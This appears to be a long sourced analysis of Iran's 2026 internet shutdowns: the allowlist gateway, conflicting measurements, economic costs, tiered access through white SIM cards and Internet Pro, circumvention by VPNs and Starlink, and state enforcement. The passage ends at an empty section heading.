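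The decision to reopen was contested. On 12 May President Masoud Pezeshkian created a committee on internet policy under his first vice-president. On 25 May it voted nine to two to restore access, and connections began to return at about noon UTC the next day. Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) reports that four complainants persuaded the Administrative Court of Justice to suspend the committee, but the government continued anyway, arguing that the committee drew its authority from the Supreme National Security Council. One of the four, Rasoul Jalili, sits on the Supreme Council of Cyberspace. Ten days earlier he had argued on television for compulsory identification of users and different levels of access for different groups. RFE/RL reported that another member of that council, Mohammad Sarafraz, said on 23 May that Chinese hardware for permanently restricting the internet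 was already in the country.

The vote ended the shutdown but left the filtering in place. Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) found YouTube and Instagram heavily restricted, as they had been before January. A month later, according to Habibinia's *Post-war internet in Iran* (2026), users complained that speeds had fallen further, and an industry source attributed the limits to conditions set by the Supreme National Security Council. At least some Iranians could still reach foreign servers in the autumn. The message that denied them access to ChatGPT in October came from the American side, so their requests were leaving Iran.

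### What two studies measured from abroad

Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka combined three kinds of data. They took daily counts of visible Iranian machines from Censys, a company that scans the whole internet, and compared them with a baseline of about 935,000 in early January. They checked whether other networks had routes to each address block allocated to Iran. Starting in April, they also sent probes from Istanbul, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Singapore and New York to one fixed address in each of 4,417 Iranian blocks.

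The number of visible machines fell to about 19,000 in January and to between 10,000 and 11,000 in late March. Those still visible behind TIC's gateway belonged mostly to infrastructure such as the core of the mobile operator MCCI, hosting companies and the state backbone. The company behind the video sites Aparat and Filimo stayed partly visible because five of its fifteen address blocks ran through a British content delivery network, and TIC could not discard traffic to those blocks without disrupting the network's other customers.

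The evidence for central enforcement is the timing and uniformity of the changes. In January the number of visible machines fell by 98.7 per cent at state telecoms, 95.5 per cent at commercial providers and 94.4 per cent at mobile operators, although different companies run them. In April about 97 per cent of the probed addresses did not respond, and the figure hardly varied among the five cities. On 26 May the same 430 or so blocks changed state within 18 hours, as seen from all five cities.

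The probes could not show where on the route the packets disappeared, and one instruction sent to many companies might produce a similar pattern. They also ran only about twice a day, so they missed some of the sequence. Filterwatch reports that fixed lines came back first on 26 May and mobile networks about four hours later. This order is consistent with a single operator at the border, but the change was more gradual than it appears in the probe data.

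Aceto and colleagues used other people's measurements, including those of IODA, Cloudflare and OONI, and added traffic volumes from an international carrier that supplies TIC. A confidentiality agreement prevented them from naming the carrier. They too found that traffic collapsed in January while the IPv4 routes stayed up, and they infer filtering at the edge of the network. Because their sources overlap with those of other studies, their agreement is weaker confirmation than independent data would provide. Only the carrier's data are new, and nobody outside the study can check them.

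The state had its own gateway but still had to involve the operators. Irancell's chief executive, Alireza Rafiei, lost his job over the January shutdown. Press reports suggested that he had resisted it, but people in the industry told Filterwatch that the dispute was about the technical method for carrying it out.

Counting machines is an unreliable way to measure a shutdown, as the Censys work shows. After each reopening the count rose to about 3.3 million, 3.6 times the baseline, but Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that about 89 per cent of these machines appeared on one UDP port and sent identical 46-byte replies. Equipment at the border was forging these replies, including from addresses that no device can hold. The forgeries also explain an apparent recovery between early April and mid-May, when the count rose sevenfold while almost nothing became reachable.

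### Filtering by source address

Every packet carries its sender's address. A gateway that uses an allowlist of source addresses discards any packet whose sender isn't on the list, without having to read the contents or recognise the protocol. Disguising a VPN as web browsing gets it past a filter that looks for VPNs, but not past the allowlist if the sender's address isn't on it.

The best test of an allowlist in Iran is *A Swift Look into the Internet Allowlist in Iran*, by lunarcanvas, a contributor to net4people, a forum on censorship. The figures come from a summary by Lantern (2026), which extracted them with an AI model and advises readers to review them before relying on them. The test used spoofing, in which one computer sends packets that carry other computers' addresses as their source. If a packet with a given Iranian address arrives outside the country, the gateway has let that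 address through. This let one person check 11,766,454 Iranian addresses without access to the machines behind them.

About 2,000 addresses (0.017 per cent) got through before 26 May, and about 8,000 (0.07 per cent) did afterwards. Most of the additions belonged to the cloud company ArvanCloud. Traffic from abroad was also restricted to an allowlist. Even after the reopening, only about 2.8 per cent of the foreign address blocks tested could reach the test machine in Iran, while more than 70 per cent could reach comparable machines elsewhere.

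The old blocklist still applied to some addresses on the new allowlist. Lantern reports that about half of 737 allowlisted addresses faced no filtering by site name. The others could connect abroad but could not open sites such as hrw.org or tiktok.com.

It would be a mistake to conclude that only 0.07 per cent of Iranians were online in June. Other measurements of the same reopening gave very different results:

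| Measurement | Result after 26 May | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Network capacity, from monitors that Filterwatch cites | 86% | Before the disruption |
| Traffic volume, from Madory's company Kentik | about 60% by 29 May | Before 8 January |
| Traffic volume, from Cloudflare | 40% at its peak on 26 May | The highest level in 2026 |
| Address blocks that answered a probe, from Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka | about 10.5% | One address in each of 4,417 blocks |
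| Source addresses that got through, from Lantern | about 0.07% | 11,766,454 Iranian addresses |

Traffic could not have recovered to 60 per cent if only 8,000 people were connecting across the border. Iranian operators put many subscribers behind one shared address, so one entry on the list may cover thousands of people. Some networks also discard packets with false source addresses, so a forged packet would fail there even if a real subscriber's packet succeeded. The test shows that the gateway treated addresses differently and that the list grew on 26 May, but it cannot show how many people had access or who they were.

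Measurements also conflict over universities. The address test found that university networks had almost full access for incoming traffic before 26 May. In IPinfo's (2026) weekly census of addresses that answer a ping, academic networks were mostly at or above their earlier levels during the second shutdown. However, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found no visible machines at the University of Tehran or Sharif University on at least 12 of 14 days in late March and early April. The forged replies were especially common in university address space, which may have distorted some scan results. The universities may also have gained access later in the spring.

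### What the shutdowns cost

The most widely repeated estimate of the economic loss in January is 5 trillion tomans a day. Filterwatch (2026) also gives a total of 90 trillion for the 18 days, but this is just the daily figure multiplied by 18. Filterwatch doesn't explain how the estimate was made or whether it covers the whole economy or only online business, so it is at best a guide to scale. Multiplying the daily figure by 88 for the second shutdown would be even less reliable, because exceptions kept some firms trading while others ran out of money.

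Filterwatch says that 10 million people depend on the digital economy for their livelihoods and that online businesses could survive a shutdown for about 20 days. The communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, also gave a figure of around 10 million in an opinion article during the second shutdown. This figure counts the people exposed to a loss and does not measure how much each of them lost.

A national survey in May shows more clearly who suffered. The president's executive deputy published it to defend the reopening, and a source told Filterwatch that the polling agency ISPA had carried it out. When asked how the restrictions had affected them, 47.5 per cent of respondents reported harm to business or lower income, 36.1 per cent reported disruption to education, and 30.7 per cent reported trouble keeping in touch with family and friends. About 16 per cent had noticed no real effect. While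 8.2 per cent wanted to keep the restrictions as they were, 78 per cent called access to the internet unfair. The government had an interest in these results, and Filterwatch gives no sample size. But people in Iran have reason to be careful about criticising state policy to a pollster, which would tend to make the survey understate opposition.

The harm went beyond lost income. During the bombing, people could not find out whether their relatives were safe, and Madory describes a black market in data at prices few could afford. Reopening the border did not immediately end the disruption. On 28 May, TIC's chief executive, Behzad Akbari, asked the public for patience and said that restoring international traffic would take several days because the disruption had lasted so long.

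### The government's security case

Officials justified both shutdowns as national security measures that would deny intelligence to Iran's enemies and limit cyberattacks. The argument is stronger for the second shutdown, because Iran was under bombardment from 28 February and attackers had hit its banks and communications during the war of June 2025. The first, in January, came during mass protests and coincided with a crackdown that killed thousands of people.

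Hashemi said in May that about 500 communications sites had come under attack during the war without much disruption to daily life. Filterwatch takes him to mean cyberattacks and asks what the shutdown achieved if hundreds of them got through. That reading is doubtful because a site in telecoms is usually a mast or an exchange, and Iran was being bombed. He may have meant physical damage, which no internet shutdown could have prevented, so his remark doesn't show whether the shutdown reduced cyberattacks.

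The exceptions are harder to reconcile with the official explanation. In early March a government spokesperson said that access was going to people who could "carry the voice of the government further". The Tehran University sociologist Javadi Yeganeh complained that military officials and diplomats kept full access, though an enemy would be more likely to target them than the ordinary people who had lost theirs. A government could reasonably keep its own officials connected in wartime and protect their devices in other ways, but giving people access because they will repeat official messages does nothing to protect a network.

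### Listing what an economy needs

Blocking everything by default worked well. Aceto and colleagues conclude that circumvention tools that relied on ordinary connections could not work during the January blackout, although Filterwatch heard of a few minor successes. With an allowlist, the authorities don't have to hunt for new VPN servers, but they do have to find out which foreign services banks, shops, hospitals and software companies depend on. The organisations may never have written down many of these dependencies.

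After 26 May, continuing problems showed how long such a list would have to be. Network specialists in Iran reported that notifications failed in many apps because they relied on Firebase, a Google service. Some content delivery networks were still unreachable, which also slowed domestic sites. Google's text messages with login codes did not arrive, so people who could reach their accounts could not sign in. Throttling or faulty equipment may have caused some of this. But an official who approves a shopping app could easily miss that it also needs a notification service, a delivery network and a foreign company's text messages.

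The authorities were still adding entries to the allowlist late in the second shutdown. Around the seventh week, the communications ministry announced negotiations to reopen addresses "related to essential public needs". One way to find those addresses is to make businesses report them, as in a pilot scheme at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce that required merchants to register fixed addresses in return for access.

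Madory and ASL19 both argue that exceptions for businesses made the shutdown easier to prolong by relieving pressure on the government to restore access. The lengths of the two shutdowns are consistent with that, though the war also gave the government a stronger reason to keep access closed. But anyone on the allowlist could share their connection. Approved users' traffic dropped suddenly on 15 March, when the authorities were reportedly cracking down on people who had shared their access.

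## White SIM cards and Internet Pro

Long before Iran put the whole country behind an allowlist, it exempted chosen people from its filters by marking their mobile lines. Iranians call such a line a "white" SIM card. Its owner can open X, Telegram or Instagram without a VPN.

### From 100 journalists to a class of users

The practice goes back at least to April 2018, when Iran banned Telegram. *The New Map of Tiered Internet Access in Iran* (Saremifar, 2026) describes how a Culture Ministry official then announced unfiltered internet for 100 journalists. Each applicant had to give the ministry their civil registration details, the name of their outlet and a mobile number. A few months later the communications minister, Mohammad Javad Azari Jahromi, conceded that critics were right to complain of discrimination, but he offered to connect as many journalists as the Culture Ministry chose to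 list.

Other groups later gained access too. Saremifar associates fully exempt lines with government officials, senior figures in the regime and its propagandists. Access for academics was easier to defend in public. In November 2025, students at the University of Tehran could open YouTube on the campus and dormitory networks, though the communications ministry and the telecoms regulator both said that no directive had authorised this. Filterwatch's *Digital Repression in Iran* (2025) traces the spread of tiered access in universities to an undisclosed 32-article resolution of the Supreme Council of Cyberspace, which the government was applying in stages in October 2025.

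In late 2025, X began to show where accounts were based, which drew attention to the white lines. Ordinary Iranians reach X through VPNs, which make them appear to be abroad, so an account that X placed in Iran was probably using an exempt line. Iran International's *Iran keeps loyal voices online as public faces record internet blackout* (2026) reports that in early December President Masoud Pezeshkian promised to have the white lines "turned black" so that their owners would learn what filtering was like.

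The January shutdown reportedly disabled even privileged SIM cards. But when the authorities cut international access again on 28 February, white SIM cards, newsrooms and some government systems stayed connected from the first hours, according to Filterwatch's *The Digital Frontline*. In August, Filterwatch's *A Fraying Connection* (2026) still listed white SIM cards among the privileges in use.

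### Applying for Internet Pro

Internet Pro put the exemption on sale. Businesses had complained to a representative of the Supreme National Security Council (SNSC) about their losses in the January shutdown. According to Iranian newspapers that Saremifar cites, the council's secretary then ordered that a way be found to keep businesses connected during future shutdowns. The first reports of the service appeared on 25 February, three days before the bombing began. At that point only one operator, MCI, sold it, and only to the first 500 users who registered. Irancell and Rightel later got permission to sell similar services.

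On 14 April the communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, explained the government's thinking in the newspaper *Shargh*, using phrases such as "internet sovereignty" and "stable communications". Filterwatch's *From the Open Internet to Internet Sovereignty* interprets the article as a declaration that the public would permanently lose access to the foreign internet and only selected users would have it. Hashemi's phrases are vaguer than that, and he has also said that tiered access "has no validity". The general reopening six weeks later counts against the prediction, at least in its strongest form.

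A merchant in Tehran who imports machine parts and wants the service would first need papers showing that she qualifies, such as an operating licence or a trader's commercial card. She would then enter her personal and business details on her mobile operator's portal and supply the licence or her firm's economic code. The operator then checks that her national ID number matches the registered owner of the SIM card, so a line in a relative's name would fail. Some merchants also have to apply in person at the Chamber of Commerce and give an address.

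Applicants must then sign a commitment. Under the rules first announced, only organisations could apply. The organisation signed one commitment, and each employee who would use the service signed another. The organisation's size and type of work determined how many employees could use it. A form that circulated on social media asks the user to accept responsibility for using the "international internet". Once the merchant has signed and the operator has approved her, it activates the service on her line and gives her an IP address, often a fixed one. From then on, the authorities can monitor and trace what she does.

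Filterwatch found in March that, in practice, almost anyone with a business licence and enough money could get the service, because hardly anyone enforced the rule limiting it to business use. Photographs on social media appear to show an MCI booth selling it in person, and Saremifar concludes that operators were offering it to ordinary consumers in at least some cases.

### What the service opens

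Early reports described Internet Pro as unfiltered, but later accounts are more mixed. Three MCI customers told Filterwatch that by 4 April they could use WhatsApp, on the grounds of "business needs", but not Telegram. *The price of access* (Payande, 2026), a study based on ten interviews with business owners, technicians and users in Iran, also found that approved SIM cards gave access to only a narrow set of services.

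The accounts probably differ because customers had different profiles. Researchers have sorted Internet Pro into several categories by examining which services users could open. In Saremifar's interpretation, academics get YouTube, one group of journalists gets WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram, X and YouTube, and another group gets the same list, apparently without WhatsApp. A category labelled "white" seems to have no restrictions. The government has published no policy explaining the categories, so these interpretations rest on short labels and lists of open services.

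The entry for business support lists three protocols, IPsec, L2TP and GRE, and no apps. Companies use these protocols to link offices and reach servers abroad, and Iran's protocol filter normally blocks such connections. A firm with this profile could run its own corporate VPN, which is more useful to an exporter than access to Instagram.

Another profile, for ordinary users, opens protocols in general but keeps the ban on "criminal content". This is close to the access every Iranian had before January. Saremifar calls it a resale of the old censored internet. That description fits because customers pay extra and give up their anonymity to get filtered access again.

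### What it costs

Iranian sources quote prices in rials or tomans (one toman is ten rials). Dollar equivalents of these prices are unreliable because sources use different exchange rates. *Iran's two-tier internet access fuels anger and exposes cracks in the regime*, by Lister and Karimi for CNN, converts wages at an implied rate of about 83,000 tomans to the dollar, while Filterwatch used a rate of about 190,000 in August. The average monthly wage, which CNN puts at 20 to 35 million tomans, is a better basis for comparison.

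In February the special SIM card cost 2,178,000 tomans. By about May customers were paying 2.8 million to activate the service and around 2 million for 50 gigabytes to use within a year. The total of 4.8 million is between 14 and 24 per cent of an average month's wage. These are the prices per gigabyte:

| Type of access | Tomans per gigabyte | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mobile internet | 8,000 | Lister and Karimi |
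| Circumvention tools before the war | about 10,000 | Payande |
| Internet Pro, for blocked sites (February) | 40,000 | Filterwatch |
| Internet Pro, beyond the package (about May) | about 40,000 | Lister and Karimi |
| Black-market connections during the war | 400,000 to 700,000 | Payande |

Internet Pro was expensive compared with ordinary service, but its officially approved price was at most a tenth of what people without approval were paying on the black market. This gave every approved customer a reason to resell.

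### The databases behind the gate

After an official approves a merchant, the network's equipment must be able to recognise her traffic. Two databases supply most of the information required. SHAHKAR matches national ID numbers with mobile numbers, and HAMTA registers each handset's IMEI, an identifying serial number. Biometric Update's *Iran marries surveillance infrastructure, national ID to control population* quotes a report that calls these and related systems the backbone of state surveillance, partly because they let the authorities restrict access centrally. A third system, SIAM, gives real-time access to a user's location, call history and connection data, according to *Irancell*, a profile of the mobile operator.

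To check the merchant's SIM card, the operator makes the comparison SHAHKAR was built for. After that, her line identifies her. If the operator also gives the line a fixed IP address, that address can be added to the border gateway's allowlist. Engineers outside Iran have not confirmed that Internet Pro works exactly this way. Lister and Karimi report only that it appears to send approved users through less restricted gateways.

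The legal basis predates the service. In September 2019 the Supreme Council of Cyberspace approved a system of verified identities for every kind of online interaction, from technical to political, according to Filterwatch's *National Cyberspace Identity Validation System*. RaazNet, which investigates surveillance in Iran, points out that filtering everyone hurts a state politically, whereas a state that knows who is behind each connection can pressure particular people instead.

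The same records make it easy to take access away. Since January, journalists and ordinary users have had their SIM cards suspended without notice. According to Filterwatch, some learned that the authorities had "flagged" their online activity and that they had to delete posts or sign pledges to get their lines back. In August, Ghazi's *Iranians Say SIM Card Cutoffs Have Become A Tool To Punish Critics* described the suspensions as one of the authorities' more effective punishments, with consequences well beyond the loss of phone service.

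The databases can't establish who is using the connection. If the merchant shares her phone's signal with a neighbour, or sets up an office computer to relay strangers' traffic, only her approved address appears at the gateway. HAMTA might show that her SIM card had moved to another handset, but not that ten people were sharing that handset's connection. The undertakings address this by making her answerable for whatever passes over her line. A related form, from a service called Taknet, goes further and requires a company or hotel that provides internet access to identify its users and keep records of what they do.

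### Leaked codes and resold SIM cards

The first known leak involved a different scheme, an internal MCI project called the Stable Communication Network, which gave selected people unrestricted access from the start of the war. On 2 March, Telegram channels that sell VPNs began advertising a short code that anyone on MCI's network could dial to buy unfiltered data without approval, at about 40,000 tomans a gigabyte.

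Unnamed informants told Filterwatch, which obtained documents about the project, that companies involved in Iran's filtering might have leaked the codes. Filterwatch names Douran, which also does business in the VPN market. MCI's codes stopped working after the exposure, but the same informants said the project continued with new ones under the operator's network security directorate.

Internet Pro SIM cards reached the black market too, and the public argument grew through April. The head of the judiciary, Gholamhossein Mohseni Ejei, called the profiteering unacceptable and ordered the prosecutor general to investigate. The state inspection agency summoned MCI's chief executive. When journalists who had lost their white lines complained to Irancell, it replied that operators only distribute the internet and have no part in setting access levels.

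Resale was hard to stop because it was so profitable. An Internet Pro package of 50 gigabytes cost 4.8 million tomans, but at wartime black-market prices the data would have sold for 20 to 35 million, about a month's average wage. With that much profit available, a signed pledge is a weak deterrent unless the authorities can detect sharing, and a buyer who uses data at an ordinary pace looks much like the customer who signed.

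### The dispute over who had approved it

A nurses' union with 300,000 members and several lawyers' groups rejected Internet Pro, which was meant to favour their members, in solidarity with people who had no access. The Iranian Psychiatric Association warned that unequal access could increase stress and reduce public trust. The Iran Reform Front, an alliance of moderate factions, said people saw the policy as supporting the black market in VPNs.

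The elected government tried to distance itself from the system. In April, Pezeshkian's office called the restrictions unfair and complained that the agencies responsible had never explained the reasons for it. An adviser to Hashemi told reporters that the communications ministry had nothing to do with Internet Pro, and a deputy minister said security bodies set its terms. But the government's spokesperson said the SNSC had approved the service to keep businesses connected in a crisis.

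Pezeshkian's record makes his objections less convincing. *Iran Passes Bylaw Expanding Censorship with Tiered Internet Policy* (Shahrzad, 2025) reports that he was present in July 2025 when the Supreme Council of Cyberspace approved a bylaw on digital businesses that critics saw as a step towards tiered access. He was familiar with the policy, though he may have disliked it and lacked the votes to stop it.

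The argument for Internet Pro is that firms could keep working. An importer who can't reach a supplier, or a software company cut off from its servers, loses money every day, and the workers it lays off are no better off because everyone else is disconnected too. Some businesses asked for this kind of access. On the third day of the war, an official of the national computer trade body urged the government to give online firms separate bandwidth and access. The business profile includes protocols for linking offices, which suggests that its designers considered what companies need.

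But the benefit was small compared with the damage. Human Rights Activists in Iran, a group based abroad, put the cost of lost internet access at about $1.8 billion over two months, close to an estimate from Iran's Chamber of Commerce. Internet Pro was on sale while these losses built up, and nobody can say how much larger they would have been without it. Freelancers and small online sellers were the least likely to qualify for it because they often have no licence or commercial card.

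An unnamed official told the Fars news agency that the general restrictions were meant to prevent destructive cyberattacks. Saremifar asks why the state would then sell open protocols to anyone who registered, and suggests that the real aim is to be able to trace and punish users. The objection is strong but not conclusive, because fewer connections do give attackers fewer ways in, whoever owns them. But registration adds little to that protection, since a foreign hacker can break into a registered merchant's computer as easily as anyone else's, so it makes more sense as a way to control the merchant.

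### The bill before parliament

Iran built most of this on council resolutions and security orders. In February 2026 the government also approved a ten-year strategy for "electronic passive defence", which requires the communications ministry to be able to separate the domestic network from the outside world. Parliament has been working on a corresponding law. Filterwatch's *Government and Parliament Propose Dozens of Plans, Bills, and Regulations* (2025) reports that members submitted a bill on the "Regulation of Cyberspace" on 2 August 2025, covering levels of access and punishments for certain users.

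Lawmakers received a new draft under that name on 26 August 2026. According to critics cited in RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill*, it closely resembles an earlier bill, which parliament dropped after a public outcry. The draft omits some of that bill's most disputed provisions. But it would put the Supreme Council of Cyberspace in charge of the country's internet gateways, according to Azadlıq Radiosu's *İranda internetə nəzarətlə bağlı köhnə layihə yeni adla geri qayıdır*. The cybersecurity expert Pouyesh Azizeddin told the broadcaster that the council would then write the rules, regulate and, in a sense, judge.

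In May a member of the council had to go to court to oppose the reopening, and the government went ahead anyway. If the council managed the gateways, its members would have a more direct way to resist a reopening in the next shutdown.

Progress since then has been slow. *Iranian Regime's Parliament Moves to Tighten Internet Controls* (Galestan, 2026), published by an exiled opposition group, cites a 29 October report in the Tehran newspaper *Etemad* that a special parliamentary committee was reviewing the controls. On 21 November, *Iran's internet bill targets anonymity by tying accounts to real identities* (Abedi, 2026) described the internet bill as still before parliament. The bill would require online services to verify their users' identities. SHAHKAR already links a person to a phone line, and the bill would also link them to each account.

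### Whether exemptions make a shutdown last longer

Madory and ASL19 think that exemptions helped to prolong the second shutdown. The war is another possible explanation, but the fighting accounts for only part of the shutdown's length. It lasted 40 days by Payande's count, and the shutdown continued for about seven weeks afterwards. Officials still feared further attacks during those weeks, so the war still had an influence.

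A company that regains its own internet access has less reason to press for everyone else's. There is some evidence of this, as the computer trade body's official asked for separate access for online firms, which would exempt them from the shutdown rather than end it.

Exemptions also created opposition. They gave nurses and lawyers a specific grievance to organise around, and gave the reformists an issue on which they expected public support. By late May the president's side was using public anger over unfair access to justify reopening. The number of Internet Pro customers would help to show whether the exemptions relieved more pressure than they created, but the only available figure is the initial cap of 500, and a scheme of that size could hardly have relieved much. The claim is more secure if it covers all exemptions, including those for banks, ministries and state media, because the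 government could not have kept working through such a long cut without them.

### Who gains from keeping the restriction

Operators had a financial incentive to sell Internet Pro, which brought in five times the ordinary price per gigabyte, or twelve times if the activation fee is spread over a 50-gigabyte package. MCI, which sold it first, belongs to a consortium with close ties to the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that hardliners rely on.

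Even so, the operators as companies probably lost money from the shutdown. International traffic fell below 1 per cent of normal when it began. Even if all that traffic had been Internet Pro, at twelve times the usual price, it would have replaced only about an eighth of the lost sales. This estimate is rough, because approved traffic grew later and the operators still sold domestic data. But raising general internet prices is an easier way for an operator to increase revenue. Filterwatch's *From Quiet Price Hikes to Official Approval* reports that on 23 October, when most customers were back online, the authorities allowed internet prices to rise by up to 40 per cent, the third increase in less than a year.

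The claim is more convincing for individuals. Someone who can approve an application, leak a dialling code or resell a line profits from the gap between the official and black-market prices, which disappears when access reopens. Intermediaries told Payande that some sellers made exceptionally large sums during the war. The judiciary's own complaint about corrupt allocation suggests that officials or operators' staff were involved, though it does not show how many.

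The SNSC, not these people, had the authority to keep the border closed, and the evidence that its members acted for money is thin. Their interest in control is enough to explain the policy. Profiteering more likely affected how the gate worked, by giving the people who ran it a reason to let the wrong customers through.

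## How Iranians got around the gateway

In June 2025, just before the war with Israel, 78.6 per cent of Iranian internet users told the polling agency ISPA that they used a VPN or another circumvention tool. A year later, three weeks after the second shutdown of 2026 ended, the figure was 74.4 per cent. Filterwatch, which compared the two surveys, thinks some people had tired of tools that kept failing. The change in survey method may also explain the drop. ISPA ran the first survey by telephone for a trade association and the second face to face for the communications ministry, and some people won't tell a ministry's interviewer that they evade its filters. Payande cites a higher figure of 82 per cent from the Tehran Chamber of Commerce's e-commerce association.

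About three-quarters of users were getting around the ordinary filters, according to surveys taken before and after the shutdowns. Between the two surveys, the authorities twice stopped nearly all of them from doing so.

### Disguised traffic

VPNs and relays defeat the parts of the gateway that read traffic, but the authorities can still try to recognise the type of traffic or block the address of the machine abroad. Developers respond by disguising the traffic as something ordinary and changing machines often.

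Psiphon, a free app built for censored countries, has several ways of connecting and switches between them when one fails. Tor sends each connection through several volunteers' computers, so that no single volunteer can see both who the user is and what they are looking at. Both also recruit people abroad to run small temporary relays, Tor through its Snowflake system and Psiphon through its Conduit app. These relays run on thousands of home connections that come and go, which are much harder for a censor to list than a company's servers.

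During the June 2025 shutdown, Psiphon kept about 1.5 million users, roughly a third of its usual number, according to Lantern's summary of the Miaan Group report. TechRadar's *Iranians are resilient; they always find ways to speak* reports that Psiphon gained another 500,000 in the first week of January 2026, when the authorities were slowing connections city by city. Psiphon's *To Russians with Love* (2026) gives the highest count, more than 9.5 million users on 30 January, which is over a tenth of the population.

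Psiphon describes that day as the peak of the restrictions, but most Iranian networks had come back by 27 January. The record therefore dates from the heavily filtered period after the shutdown, when tools that relied on ordinary connections could work again.

Psiphon says that about 200,000 Iranians abroad signed up to run Conduit relays within two weeks, and that their devices carried nearly half of its traffic to Iran. The figures come from a post asking Russians abroad to run relays too. Tests by OONI volunteers seem to contradict them, since they found Psiphon blocked before and after the shutdown. Both could be right if the filters blocked some of Psiphon's connection methods on some networks, because the app would then have tried others.

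Tor use in Iran followed the same course. It fell almost to zero after 8 January. Snowflake Daily Operations (2026), which raises money to run a server that Snowflake traffic passes through, reports that the server's number of users tripled between 21 and 27 January, as Iran's connections returned intermittently. Use returned to its earlier level in February and fell abruptly after 28 February. In April, the few foreign addresses reachable from Iran were not enough for Snowflake to work. Users and bandwidth nearly doubled on 26 May, and the number of users tapered off in June.

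These figures show when Iranians could connect, but not how many did. The server has users in many countries, and location databases wrongly place many of its Iranian users in the United States.

Tor's Farsi helpdesk gives a rougher indication. The Tor Project reports that the helpdesk received 33 requests in March, 75 fewer than in February, presumably because people without a connection could not ask for help. Feedback later in the spring was mostly negative, with users still unable to connect. Requests rose to 115 around the time of the reopening.

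### How the state responded to VPNs

The address allowlist was the only response that stopped most VPNs, but it lasted only as long as the economy and the government could withstand it. At other times, the authorities have had to keep finding and blocking new servers. In Habibinia's *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (2026), an unnamed source in the communications sector says that officials now update their blocklists hour by hour, so new workarounds don't last long.

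The authorities have also found a block that a VPN can't get around. On 20 July 2026, the popular sports site Football 360 went offline minutes before a live broadcast. Filterwatch reports that the national registry had suspended its .ir domain. After that, no DNS server anywhere could supply the site's address. This works only against sites with Iranian domain names, which are mostly the domestic services the government wants people to use.

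Slow connections may discourage people more than blocking does. Filterwatch's *Network Monitoring May 2026* (2026) found that after the reopening, traffic per connected device was the lowest on record. Forged replies from the border had greatly inflated the number of Iranian machines that scans detected, so the average would be too low if the device count came from such scans. But users also complained of slow connections, and in May several sources told DW that WhatsApp did not work even with a VPN.

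### Satellite terminals

A Starlink terminal exchanges data with satellites about 550 kilometres up, and the satellites pass it to the internet outside Iran. The traffic never crosses either Iranian gateway, so neither the filters nor the allowlist affects it. Near a land border, a phone with a foreign SIM card can sometimes bypass the gateways too, if it is within range of a mast in the next country. There seems to be no public estimate of how many people do this.

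Nobody outside SpaceX, the company that owns Starlink, knows how many terminals are in Iran. The published estimates also count different things:

| Date | Estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | more than 20,000 subscriptions | Forbes |
| Reported March 2026 | at least 30,000 subscriptions, over 100,000 users | An Iranian trade body |
| Start of 2026 | at least 50,000 terminals | Witness, a human rights group |
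| March 2026 | more than 50,000 terminals | Ahmadian, an activist |
| June 2026 | about half a million people with access | Unsourced, in Habibinia |

The New Arab's *Iranian intelligence seizes hundreds of Starlink devices as internet blackout continues* (2026) relays the two subscription figures. The Witness estimate comes from The National's *Smuggling ring funnels Starlink into blacked out Iran, report says* (2026), and Ahmadian gave the March figure to Al-Monitor (2026).

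The trade body's figures imply a little over three users per subscription. At that rate, 50,000 terminals would serve about 170,000 people. Serving half a million would require either ten people per terminal or many more terminals than anyone else has estimated. Ten per terminal is possible during a shutdown, when neighbours share, but half a million is best treated as an upper limit. Even that would be less than 1 per cent of Iran's more than 75 million internet users.

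High prices limited the number of Starlink terminals in Iran. Payande found that a terminal that sold for about $550 in neighbouring countries cost up to $2,000 in Iran. In March Ahmadian put the price at about $4,000, partly because the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had cut off a smuggling route. That was between nine months' and three years' average wages, depending on the exchange rate. After the January crackdown, Starlink waived its subscription fee for new users in Iran, so they no longer needed a way to pay it without Visa or Mastercard, which don't work there. They still had to find a terminal.

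The US government smuggled thousands of Starlink terminals into the country, according to *Iran calls seized Starlink gear 'lawful spoils'* (2026), a Reuters report published by Al-Monitor. The Jerusalem Post notes that a US licence issued in 2022 already allowed American technology firms to offer Iranians services that bypass the state's filters.

### Jamming, seizure and prosecution

The government can't filter Starlink, so it has tried to disrupt the radio link and find the equipment. Jamming began within days of the January shutdown. Withington, an analyst whom Supercluster interviewed, thinks the authorities probably jammed the GPS signals a terminal uses to determine its position, which it needs to find the satellites.

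The effect of the jamming varied from place to place. Euronews (2026) reports that users in parts of Tehran lost up to 40 per cent of their packets. Aceto and colleagues cite losses of up to 80 per cent in some areas and little or no disruption elsewhere. Rashidi of the Miaan Group told NPR (Ruwitch, 2026) that the jamming seemed to go neighbourhood by neighbourhood and that Iran lacked the technology to stop Starlink altogether. A jammer only affects terminals within its range, so covering a whole country would take a great many jammers.

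Seizures rose sharply during the war but took only a small share of the terminals. Police had confiscated 108 in the first nine months of the Iranian year that began in March 2025. In August 2026 a police commander announced 997 seizures and 163 detentions in four months, according to TRT Haber's *İran polisi*. The monthly rate was about twenty times the earlier one, but the 997 made up only 2 per cent of an estimated 50,000 terminals. The intelligence ministry also claimed to have taken hundreds in March, and state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran dismantles terrorist cells in Kordestan, seizes 70 Starlink devices* (2026) reported 70 more in November. With these included, the total is still a few per cent.

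The punishments are meant to frighten other owners. Owning a terminal carries six months to two years in prison, and importing more than ten satellite devices carries up to ten years. A law parliament passed after the June 2025 war lets courts impose the death penalty where they find espionage or a threat to security. HRANA's *3,121 Prosecuted, 2,406 Held Under Iran's Espionage Law* reports that security agencies increasingly link Starlink use to such accusations, though its totals cover everyone charged under the law, not only Starlink users.

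Enforcement also makes people distrust one another. Habibinia reports that agencies set traps for would-be buyers, and that Starlink users can give themselves away by opening Iranian websites, which can detect that the connection comes from a satellite service. Heise's *Iranian authorities confiscate Starlink terminals and arrest sellers* reports that the authorities also blocked some users' bank accounts.

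In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that Iranian forces had themselves used Starlink in attacks on American bases. SpaceX called the report "patently false", but the newspaper stood by it. Iran's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied the report, but described seized terminals as lawful spoils and said the authorities that confiscated them could decide how to use them.

### Sharing a connection

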